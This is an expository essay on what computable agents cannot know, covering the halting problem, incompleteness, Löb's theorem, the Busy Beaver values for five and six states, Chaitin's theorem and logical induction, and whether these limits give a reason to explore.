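# What Computable Agents Cannot Know About Arithmetic, Themselves and Other Machines, and Whether This Gives Them Reason to Explore

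## What programs can compute and what theories can prove

A computable agent is one whose choices are the output of a program, a fixed set of instructions that turns what the agent has observed into what it does next. It may be a chess engine, a robot's controller or an idealised reasoner in a mathematical paper. Logicians have known since the 1930s that every such agent has limits. No program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running, and none can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing some falsehoods. Because the agent is itself a program, some of the questions it cannot answer concern programs like itself. They may be about another player in a game, a successor it is about to install or its own next choice.

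An agent that cannot work everything out in advance may have a reason to explore. Whether it does depends on what it cannot work out and on what "explore" means. Answering both questions requires some tools from logic and the theory of computation.

### Programs and the halting problem

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has an unlimited tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. The machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies, and the rule specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The machine stops when it enters a designated halting state. Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact definition of "computable" in the mid-1930s, and the definitions proved equivalent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*).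 The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions cover everything anyone could compute by following mechanical rules. A program in any ordinary programming language can therefore take the place of a Turing machine here.

The text of one program can be the input of another, as happens in every compiler. A single universal machine can run the code of all the others with fairly little slowdown. Simulating T steps of another machine takes on the order of T log T steps, according to the University of Washington lecture notes *counting arguments for turing machines*.

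The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and input, whether the program ever stops. Simulation, which means running the program, eventually gives the answer if the program stops, but otherwise it continues forever without giving one.

No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose a program H could do this, printing "yes" if a program P halts on an input x and "no" if it does not. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and runs H on P with P's own text as the input. If H prints "yes", D loops forever, and if H prints "no", D halts. When D is run on its own text, it halts if and only if H prints "no". But H prints "no" if and only if D does not halt on its own text. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. *Incompleteness via the halting problem* (Avigad, 2005) gives the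 proof in a few lines.

This is a diagonal argument, a proof that defeats every candidate method by building an instance that does the opposite of what the method predicts. The instance depends on the candidate. A better program may well handle the D that defeated H, but it will have a D of its own. (Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's paper of 1936–7. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects a long row of such attributions under a title that puts them in doubt.)

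### Theories and what they leave open

A theory is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything that follows from them by logic. A proof in the theory is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Checking a proof is therefore mechanical. Fenner (2007), in *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, estimates that a student who did well in a compilers course could write the checker in a few weeks. A program can also search for proofs by checking every possible text in order of length (256 of one character, 65,536 of two, and so on). This search is too slow to be practical, but given unlimited time it would find every proof.

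The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual first-order axioms for the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. A few axioms fix how zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication behave. The rest are instances of induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one such axiom for each property its language can express, so it has infinitely many, but a program can easily check whether a given statement is one of them. Since a text file can be read as a binary number, PA can also express statements about programs, such as "P halts on x". It proves every true statement of that form, because the record of a finished run amounts to a proof that the run finished. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is far stronger and suffices for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

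A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, and *sound* if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements about the natural numbers.

Incompleteness follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. Suppose a sound theory T proved, for every program P and input x, either "P halts on x" or "P does not halt on x". We could then decide whether P halts on x by searching through the proofs in T until we found one of the two statements. We would always find one, and it would be true because T is sound. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such T exists. In *Notes on Unprovable Statements*, Trevisan (2015) gives this argument but is dissatisfied that it doesn't identify a particular statement that T can neither prove nor disprove, and that it relies on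 the notion of truth when logicians would prefer to assume only consistency.

An explicit program removes the first complaint and goes most of the way towards removing the other. Let T be any theory that contains PA (much less would do), and let Seeker be the following program:

1. Take as input the text of a program P.
2. Write down the statement "P never halts when run on P".
3. Search through all possible texts for a proof of that statement in T.
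4. Stop if a proof turns up.

Let G be the statement "Seeker never halts when run on its own text". If Seeker does halt on its own text, it has found a proof of G in T. But T proves every true halting statement, so it also proves that Seeker halts, which contradicts G. Hence if T is consistent, Seeker runs forever, so G is true and has no proof in T.

If T is consistent but not sound, it might refute G by proving the false statement that Seeker halts. No contradiction would ever surface, because however long Seeker had run, it could still be about to stop. If T is sound, it cannot prove a false statement, so G is independent, meaning that T neither proves nor refutes it. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser removed the need to assume soundness. In Fenner's version of his argument, a program searches for a proof or a refutation of the statement that it prints "yes" on its own text, and its output contradicts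 whichever it finds first. A consistent theory can therefore contain neither. This gives the modern form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, that every consistent theory with enough arithmetic leaves some statement independent.

Some theories do not contain "enough arithmetic" for Gödel's theorem to apply. The theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and a program can decide every question in it. The same is true of the elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations. Gödel's limit would not apply to an agent whose questions all fell inside such a theory, though other limits might.

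### Consistency, and Löb's theorem

The argument about Seeker showed that if T is consistent, then G. This reasoning is elementary and can be carried out in T itself. If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which no consistent T can do. So a consistent theory containing PA does not prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem. The consistency of T is itself a halting statement, since it amounts to the claim that a program searching for a contradiction in T will run forever.

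Adding "T is consistent" to T as a new axiom gives a stronger theory that proves G. But the stronger theory has its own independent sentence like G, and it cannot prove its own consistency. If T is consistent, adding "T is inconsistent" instead gives a theory with a false axiom but no contradiction, because T cannot prove that it is consistent. Aaronson calls this a "self-hating theory" in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. An agent that checked its axioms only for contradictions would not detect the false one.

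The second incompleteness theorem is a special case of a stranger result. Leon Henkin raised the question in 1952 of what happens to a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out in detail, covers much more than Henkin's sentence. Write □A for "T proves A". Löb needed three conditions, all of which hold for PA and ZFC:

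- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

Löb's theorem: if T proves □A → A, then T already proves A.

For the proof, assume that T proves □A → A. Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies, for any property that T can express, a sentence which T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence has that property. Use it to get a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ (□S → A). Then:

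1. T proves S → (□S → A). By the first two conditions, T proves □S → □(□S → A), and hence □S → (□□S → □A).
2. T proves □S → □□S by the third condition, so T proves □S → □A.
3. T proves □A → A by assumption, so T proves □S → A.
4. But □S → A is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. By the first condition T proves □S, and with line 3, T proves A.

When A is a contradiction, □A → A is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent, and the second incompleteness theorem follows. Someone who trusts PA accepts every sentence of the form "if PA proves A, then A is true", but PA itself proves such a sentence only when it also proves A. A program that acts on proofs therefore has difficulty whenever it must use proofs in a theory to decide whether to rely on proofs from that same theory.

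### Behaviour, self-reference and answers in the limit

Rice's theorem extends the impossibility of deciding halting to every property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their text looks, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a program Q has the property and a program that loops forever lacks it. Given a program P and an input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x, discards any result, and then behaves like Q. The new program has the property if and only if P halts on x, so anything that decided the property would decide halting. (If the looping program has the property, the same argument works for the property's opposite.) The theorem applies only to checkers that must answer correctly about every program. It does not rule out checkers that may output "don't know" or that always err on the safe side.

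A program can also obtain its own source code, by Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938. One way to do this is to write the program in two parts, with the front part holding a quoted copy of the back part. When the back part runs, it reconstructs the front part from the quotation and joins the two, which gives it the complete text to compute with like any other data. Maimon and Matos (2014), in *Versions of Gödel’s incompleteness Theorem*, build a Seeker this way. It takes no input, writes out its own code, searches for a proof that this code never halts, and halts if it finds one. Self-reference is therefore ordinary in software, but it does not give a program the ability to predict itself, because the program faces the same problem with its own code as with any other code.

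A question that no program can decide may still be limit computable, which means that a program can guess at the answer, revise its guess finitely many times and end on the right one, without ever indicating that it has finished. For example, a program can guess whether another program halts by starting with "no", simulating the other program, and switching to "yes" if the simulation stops. It revises its guess at most once and the final guess is always correct, but nobody looking at a "no" can tell whether it is final. Whether a program halts on *every* input is not even limit computable. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses limit computability to separate idealised learning agents that finite computation can approximate from those that it cannot.

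### Kinds of ignorance

Talk of "undecidable" questions runs several things together, and most of the overreach in this area comes from there.

Whether a single program halts on a single input is always a computable question, because one of two short programs, "print yes" and "print no", answers it correctly. Only infinite families of questions can be uncomputable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this sense of "undecidable" from another, in which a particular sentence is independent of a particular theory, meaning that the theory can neither prove nor disprove it. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it does not settle whether some surprisingly small, explicitly described Turing machines halt. Independence is always relative to a theory, since another theory can prove the sentence, if only by taking it as an axiom. A theorem that every agent of some kind fails on some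 question leaves open whether a given agent will fail on any question it actually meets.

There can be good reason to believe a statement that a theory does not prove. PA does not prove its own consistency, but nearly all mathematicians believe it is consistent, on what look like excellent grounds, and ZFC proves that PA is consistent. Anyone with good reason to think T is consistent has equally good reason to believe that G is true. John Lucas and Roger Penrose used cases like this to argue that human minds surpass all machines, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes such claims to confusion about provability. Knowledge and provability also follow different logical rules. Whatever someone knows is true by definition, but by Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove the corresponding principle about itself, that whatever it proves is true.

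Much ignorance has nothing to do with Gödel or Turing. Whether White can force a win in chess is a computable question, since a long enough search would settle it, but no existing machine can complete that search. The line between what an agent cannot work out in principle and what it lacks the resources to work out is less clean than chess suggests. Maimon and Matos show that no computable function of a provable statement's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. With such a bound, one could decide whether a program P halts by checking all proofs of "P halts" up to the bound and concluding that P runs forever if none turns up. So some short statements that T proves have only extremely long proofs, and for a working agent these statements are as out of reach in practice as the independent ones. Maimon and Matos also point out that adding the consistency of T as an axiom can shorten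 some of these proofs to a manageable length.

### What "exploration" can mean

In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, exploration means trying actions to learn their effects. For example, a commuter might take an unfamiliar road to find out how long the trip takes. Leike notes that an exploring agent gives up immediate rewards and may enter a trap from which it cannot recover. The commuter lacks an observation, which unlimited skill at proving theorems would not supply. Leike therefore distinguishes learning from planning, where the agent already has a true description of its environment and only the computation is hard.

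Exploration can also mean trying new methods or axioms. For example, a crossword solver who gets nowhere reading a clue as a definition may try reading it as an anagram, applying a new method to the same information. Incompleteness bears more directly on this kind of exploration, because it guarantees that any fixed set of axioms will leave questions open. One such question is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms leave open. In *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, the logician Rachael Alvir told Wolchover that mathematicians might still settle it by adding an axiom, finding a scheme for infinitely many, or moving to a different logic. But incompleteness does not establish which new axiom is true, or whether the open questions are useful to the agent.

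Lastly, exploration can mean *pursuing inquiry without end*, as an amateur historian does who works out when the village church was built, moves on to the mill, and neither expects nor wants to finish. On Alvir's account, Gödel often discussed an infinite sequence of logical systems, each more powerful than the last, in which every well-posed mathematical question might be answerable. Juliette Kennedy, a philosopher of mathematics, told Wolchover that we should be glad we failed to master the conceptual order, because failure was the more interesting outcome. Being glad of this depends on enjoying further questions, and a person can accept every theorem above without enjoying them.

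## The Busy Beaver and what can be known about small machines

Gödel's theorem shows that a theory like PA can neither prove nor disprove some statement, but the statement Gödel constructed is about the theory itself and would take pages to write out. Such a theory might also fail to settle much simpler questions. We can look for them with the Busy Beaver game, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. In it, we take programs in order of size, starting with the smallest, and try to determine which ones halt.

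### The function S(n)

For each n, there are finitely many Turing machines that have n states and read and write only 0 and 1. Some of them halt when started on a blank tape, meaning a tape full of 0s, and S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of these takes before halting.

A program that computed S(n) from n would solve the halting problem. Given a machine with n states, we could compute S(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never halt, because every n-state machine that halts on a blank tape does so within S(n) steps. The argument also covers machines that are given an input, because a machine can use extra states to write the input on a blank tape first. The test would also work with any number larger than S(n), so no computable function is greater than S(n) for every n.

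As with halting, each single value of S is computable, but the function as a whole is not. S is also limit computable. A program can run all the n-state machines side by side and record the length of the longest run that has ended so far. The recorded value changes finitely many times and settles on S(n), but the program doesn't indicate which change is the last.

The first values are S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107. In 1963 Radó thought the situation for four states "entirely hopeless". Twenty years later Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) = 107, though he had checked the last few machines by reading long printouts of their runs until he was satisfied that none would stop. In 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

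### How five states were settled

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this number is S(5) required showing that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration called bbchallenge did this. Most of its contributors had no academic post, and some remain anonymous.

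There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table, but most differ only in rules that the machine never uses or in the names of the states. The collaboration therefore started with an empty table and, whenever a running machine reached a missing rule, branched into every way of filling it in. This left 181,385,789 machines.

Each machine then went through a series of deciders, here meaning programs that always finish and output "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". The simplest decider looks for loops, in which a machine returns to an earlier configuration (its state, head position and tape) or repeats the same behaviour further along the tape. This decider, including the simulation it runs, settled 175,373,810 machines.

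Nearly all the other deciders look for a set of configurations that meets three conditions:

- It contains the starting configuration.
- Whenever it contains a configuration, it also contains the next one.
- It contains no configuration in which the machine halts.

A machine with such a set never halts, because it starts inside the set and has no way out. Here is a small machine for which the method works:

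| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move left, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | halt | write 1, move left, go to A |

The machine sweeps back and forth over a block of 1s that grows at both ends. The sweeps keep getting longer, so a search for loops finds nothing. Consider instead the set containing the starting configuration and every configuration in which the tape holds a single unbroken block of 1s and the head is in one of these places:

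- In state A, it is on the block or on the 0 just to its left.
- In state B, it is on the block or on the 0 just to its right.
- In state C, it is on the block.

The machine first writes a 1, moves right and enters state B, which puts the head just to the right of a block of length one. In state A, if the head reads a 1, it moves left and is still on the block or just beside it. If it reads the 0 to the left of the block, it adds a 1 to the block, moves right onto the old part and enters state B. In state B, the head moves right if it reads a 1. If it reads the 0 to the right of the block, it adds a 1, moves left onto the old part and enters state C. In state C it therefore always reads a 1, moves left and enters state A. So every step leads to another configuration in the set. The machine could halt only by reading a 0 in state C, which no configuration in the set allows.

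The set also contains configurations that never occur, such as state C at the left end of a long block. These are harmless unless the set is so broad that it includes a halting configuration, in which case the argument proves nothing.

One decider finds such sets by tracking only a few cells on each side of the head. When the head's movement brings a new cell into view, the decider tries every symbol consistent with the short strings it has already recorded on that side. There are finitely many possibilities, so it either reaches a halting rule and stops without a result, or runs out of new cases and proves that the machine never halts. Blanchard and colleagues report that this decider settled 6,005,142 machines, or 99.89 per cent of the non-halting machines left after the loop search.

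Thirteen machines remained that no decider could classify. One of them, Skelet #1, starts looping only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, and each loop takes over eight billion steps. Another, Skelet #17, in effect rewrites a list of numbers that starts as 0, 2, 4, 0. *Skelet #17 and the Fifth Busy Beaver Number* (Xu, 2024) proves that the list 0, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2^(2k), followed by 0, always leads to a longer list of the same form, ending in 2^(2k+2) and 0, so the machine runs forever.

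In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys put all of this into Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs that is now called Rocq. Coq checks that the deciders are correct and that the enumeration misses no machine. It also runs the deciders and the enumeration, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 cores. A sceptical reader has to trust Coq and read a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. A version in Lean, another proof checker, followed on 25 July 2026. According to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, Marcelo Fornet had used the language model Claude to translate all but two of the proofs about the machines.

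### Why six states are harder

There are about 33 billion six-state machines, some 180 times as many as with five states, but the main obstacle is that some of the halting ones run for far too long to simulate step by step. Blanchard and colleagues write the lower bound as S(6) > 2↑↑↑5. The number 2↑↑↑5 is the value of a tower of twos, each the exponent of the one below, whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. The bound comes from a machine that mxdys found in June 2025, and simulating it requires shortcuts that cover enormous numbers of steps at once.

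Other machines appear to run forever for reasons nobody can prove. The best known is Antihydra, which contributors singled out in June 2024. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give exact rules for it in terms of two counters, a and b, which are the lengths of two blocks of 1s on the tape. After 11 steps the machine has a = 0 and b = 4. From then on:

- If b is even, a goes up by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2.
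- If b is odd and a is above 0, a goes down by 1 and b becomes (3b + 3)/2.
- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

The pair starts as (0, 4) and goes on to (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36). Antihydra halts only if, at some point, b has been odd more than twice as often as it has been even. The rules resemble those of the Collatz problem, which has been open for decades and asks whether repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers x by 3x + 1 always leads to 1.

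If even and odd turned up like heads and tails, a would grow by half a unit per turn on average. Let p be the chance that it ever falls one below its present level. Half the time it does so at once, and half the time it first rises by 2 and then has three levels to fall, so p = 1/2 + p³/2. The relevant solution is p = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. Blanchard and colleagues raise this to the power 1,073,720,885, which is how far the counter would still have to fall after the turns already computed. The result is about 4.84 × 10^−224,394,395. This is overwhelming evidence if the coin-toss model is right, but nobody has proved that it is, and Blanchard and colleagues note that bad models of this kind have predicted certain halting for machines that provably never halt. (How to assign probabilities to such statements in general is the subject of the next section.)

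No one has proved that the question of whether Antihydra halts is independent of any standard theory. John Conway proved in 1972 that no program can decide such questions for a whole class of Collatz-like rules, but his result leaves every individual case open. Dos Santos and colleagues call it speculative that any of the known six-state machines is near the limit of what ZFC can prove. PA proves every true halting statement, so if Antihydra halts, PA proves it. A proof that PA leaves the question open would therefore also prove that Antihydra never halts.

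On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 1,303 undecided six-state machines, or 608 counting equivalent machines once. With Brady's failed prediction in mind, Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

### Where a theory stops determining S(n)

For any consistent theory T that contains PA, there is some number of states from which T no longer proves the value of S(n).

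A consistent T never proves a wrong value of S(n). Suppose S(n) = k. Some n-state machine halts after k steps, and T proves that it does, so T refutes any smaller value. A larger value would require some n-state machine to halt after exactly that many steps. A finite calculation shows that none does, and T can reproduce every finite calculation.

Let M be an N-state machine that starts on a blank tape, goes through all proofs in T and halts if it finds a contradiction. Suppose T proved S(n) = k for some n ≥ N. Adding states that M never enters makes it an n-state machine with the same behaviour. Because T is consistent, M is still running after k steps, and T can prove this by a finite calculation. Together with S(n) = k, this means T proves that M never halts. But "M never halts" means that T is consistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem T cannot prove that. So T does not prove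 the value of S(n) for any n ≥ N.

BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* credits Oscar Cunningham with the central step, which derives the consistency of T from the value of S(n). T may still prove very good lower bounds on S(n) by exhibiting machines that run for a long time, but it cannot prove that no halting machine runs longer.

Any explicit M gives an upper bound on where T fails. For set theory, people have been building smaller and smaller versions since 2016. (The bounds for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and for ZFC are the same, because the two theories prove exactly the same machines non-halting.) These are the main steps, with the checking as BusyBeaverWiki and Aaronson report it:

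| States | Date | Builder | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | depends on a result of Harvey Friedman's with no published proof |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | written up in a thesis in 2023 |
| 745 | 2023 | Johannes Riebel | written up in the same thesis |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | no formal proof listed |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | no formal proof listed |
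| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | no formal proof listed |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | "Mira", using ChatGPT | formal proof in Rocq |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | formal proof in Rocq |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | formal proof in Rocq |

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presents the 7,910-state machine. Riebel's bachelor's thesis gives a careful account of O'Rear's machine, and Aaronson calls it a tour de force in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*. Formal checking matters for these machines because one programming error among hundreds of states could make a machine halt, or run forever, for reasons unrelated to set theory. Even with a perfect check, we must still assume that ZF is consistent.

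For PA, Matthew House built a 372-state machine in February 2026, but no formal proof is listed for it. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) includes a September claim of 238 states and described a formal proof as still in progress. The 215-state machine now gives a better bound than either. If PA proved that this machine never halts, it would also prove that ZF is consistent, and therefore that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

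So the smallest n for which ZF fails to determine S(n) is between 6 and 215. The lower end holds because the proof of S(5) uses no technique that goes beyond ZF. Aaronson conjectures that ZF fails to determine S(20) and that PA fails to determine S(10). Nobody has a proof for numbers that low, and the present approach may never reach them. It involves rewriting a program that searches for contradictions so that it needs fewer states, so the results depend on how compactly people can encode the axioms. Nick Drozd, commenting on Aaronson's post when the record was 745, thought the true threshold was more like 10. ZF may well be unable to settle whether some very small machine halts, even if that machine doesn't check any axioms, but proving this would need a different idea.

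### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

Gregory Chaitin found another limit on theories by measuring the size of programs in bits. For a given programming language, the complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits.

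Chaitin's theorem is that for every consistent theory T with enough arithmetic, there is a number L such that T cannot prove, for any particular string s, that the complexity of s is greater than L.

The proof uses a program that searches all proofs in T for one that ends in a statement of this form, then prints the string s that the statement is about. The program consists of a proof checker for T, whose length is fixed, and the number L, which takes about log₂ L bits, so the whole program is shorter than L bits if L is large enough. If T proved such a statement for an L this large, the program would halt and print some s, so the complexity of s would be less than L. T proves every true statement about a finished run, so it would also prove that the complexity of s is less than L and contradict itself. A consistent T therefore proves no statement of this form when L is large enough.

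Almost all of these unprovable statements are true. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits, so the chance that a string of L + 20 coin tosses has complexity L or less is under two in a million. We can therefore be almost certain that a string produced this way has complexity above L, but T cannot prove this of any string.

The theorem concerns only lower bounds on complexity. T still proves infinitely many other statements, including ones far longer than L bits, although the theorem is sometimes taken to mean that a theory cannot prove anything more complicated than its axioms.

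Chaitin's limit is closely related to the Busy Beaver. If we knew the longest time that any halting program of at most L bits runs, we could run every program of at most L bits for that long, discard the ones still running, and check whether any of the others had printed s. An upper bound on that time would therefore settle the questions that T leaves open.

### New deciders and the reason for them

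In their Busy Beaver research, Blanchard and colleagues draw a link between undecidability and exploration, in the sense of trying new methods or axioms. They write that there is no universal decider because the halting problem is uncomputable, and that the craft lies in inventing deciders that handle large families of machines in reasonable time.

New methods mattered more than extra computing. The loop search settled over 175 million machines by running each for just 130 steps. Raising the limit to 4,100 steps settled another 55,545, and raising it to 1,050,000 settled two more. A method that looked at a few cells around the head then settled another 5.1 million. When that method stalled, contributors modified it to let each cell carry a short history of the states and symbols the head had met there, and this settled almost 900,000 more. An agent that had put all its resources into longer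 simulations would have made almost no progress.

A universal decider exists for five-state machines. It runs a machine for 47,176,870 steps, and any machine still running after that never halts. Nobody could rely on this test before the value of S(5) was proved. But because the proof fits inside ZF, a program that listed all the proofs in ZF would eventually have found it without any new ideas. That search would have taken far too long, and the new deciders avoided it. Similarly, plain simulation would have revealed Skelet #1's loop, but only after 10^51 steps.

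Difficulty alone, then, was enough to motivate the work on S(5), as it motivates the same kind of work in chess, where every question is computable. Undecidability adds a guarantee about all n taken together. Any fixed collection of deciders that never gives a wrong answer must answer "unknown" for some machine, however much the collection has grown. This does not imply that the next machine an agent meets will be one of these, or that a search for a new method will succeed. From 215 states on, new methods within ZF are not enough to determine S(n), and finding the value would require additional axioms, which a later section discusses.

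Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, go further and argue that because no program computes S(n) for every n, the Busy Beaver offers AI systems an open-ended supply of discoveries. Their system uses the language model Gemini to guess compact rules for a machine's behaviour and then prove them in Lean. It found such rules for eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed. The rules turn the question of whether each machine halts into a question about arithmetic, but the system did not answer any of these questions.

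An ordinary run of Antihydra never shows what happens when a is 0 and b is odd, so rules fitted to that run leave out the halting case. The system avoids this gap because it can start the machine in any configuration. It tries this one and finds that the machine halts. This is exploration in the sense of trying actions to learn their effects. It supplies a missing observation, and an agent would need it just as much if halting were decidable.

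The recent results on six states also don't depend on undecidability. The number of undecided machines fell from 964 on 8 September 2026 to 797 at the end of that month and 608 at the end of October. BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of September's progress to the increasing use of AI solvers. The machines removed from the list were difficult, but it was possible to prove whether they halt. Nobody knows whether settling the question for Antihydra requires a cleverer argument or a stronger axiom.

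## Assigning probabilities to unproved statements

Nobody has proved that the machine Antihydra runs forever, but the coin-toss estimate suggests that it very probably does. Mathematicians often make such judgments about unproved statements. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, recall that a new bound on the gaps between primes tempted them to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They ask how large the increase should have been. An agent that has to act without a proof needs to answer such questions, and probability theory is the obvious place to look.

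### Why ordinary probability theory fails

Probability theory deals well with missing observations, such as the result of a coin toss we haven't seen. But we may also know exactly what a program does, such as compute the 87,653rd decimal digit of π, and not have had time to work out the result.

Someone who obeys the rules of probability cannot be uncertain about the result of a calculation. One of the rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a theorem, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as they are that 1 + 1 = 2, even before doing any calculation. The same is true of every other theorem.

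The usual defence of the rules is that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But a bookmaker who has worked out the digit can make a guaranteed profit from anyone who hasn't, so only an agent that knew every logical truth would be safe from all such bookmakers.

No program can meet this standard, even with unlimited time for each answer. Suppose a program could compute the probability of any arithmetical statement to any desired accuracy, and gave probability 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes. We could then write a program C that computes a statement's probability to within 1/4 and prints "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. C would print "yes" for every provable statement and "no" for every refutable one.

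A diagonal argument rules this out. Let R be a program that obtains its own code, runs C on the statement "R prints 1", and then prints 0 if C prints "yes" and 1 if C prints "no". R always finishes, so PA refutes the statement if C prints "yes" and proves it if C prints "no". C is wrong either way, so it cannot exist, and neither can the program that computes the probabilities.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, give a different argument for the same conclusion. They go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order and choose each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of the chosen sentences above zero. The chosen sentences form a consistent set that contains PA and decides every sentence. If the probabilities were computable, a program could list this set, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

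Mercier and colleagues also show that suitable probabilities can be limit computable. The construction goes through the sentences in order again and keeps each one unless PA and the sentences already kept refute it, in which case it keeps the negation. A program can guess that there is no refutation and revise its choices when it finds one. Giving probability 1 to every sentence kept and 0 to the rest obeys all the rules, and averaging several such assignments gives values in between. But nobody can tell how far the current guess is from the final value, so Mercier and colleagues consider these probabilities useless to finite beings.

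In 1964, Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that seems natural: the probability of "every number has property F" should be the limit of the probabilities that the first ten numbers have it, the first hundred, and so on. Together with the ordinary rules of probability, this condition forces every true arithmetical sentence to have probability 1 and every false one 0, and no program can compute that assignment even in the limit. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) lists desirable properties for probabilities over sentences and proves that some assignment has all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this proposal has no computable approximation.

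A working agent therefore has to use probabilities that break the rules of probability, at least for a while. Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements*, sketched a rigorous way for real reasoners, who can make only limited deductions, to assign probabilities in pure arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues let the probabilities change from day to day and asked what would make such a sequence reasonable.

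### Prices and traders

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 0.7 on day n means that anyone may buy or sell the share that day for 70 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might hold every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters.

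A trader is a program that, on each day n, produces a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to the prices up to that day. It is efficiently computable if the time this takes is at most some fixed power of n.

To say what a trader's shares are worth before any proof arrives, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling statements true or false that makes all the theorems listed so far true and respects words like "and", "or" and "not". Call these the plausible worlds. A trader *exploits* the prices if, over all days and all plausible worlds, the value of its cash and shares never falls below some fixed amount but rises without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits. (*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a shorter statement of the same criterion.)

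Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and a proof appeared on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has paid $4.50 by the end of day 9, and in some plausible worlds it has lost all of that money. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents with each daily purchase. It exploits these prices because its possible loss never exceeds $4.50 and its gains have no limit.

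A trader can also profit from statements that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. If a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

The criterion forces the price of every statement to converge. Suppose a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6. A trader could buy one share each time the price fell below 0.4 and sell it when the price next rose above 0.6. It could never be more than 40 cents down, and it would gain at least 20 cents from each round trip, so its profit would grow without limit, which the criterion rules out. The same strategy works for any other pair of thresholds, however close together, so the prices of a logical inductor must converge.

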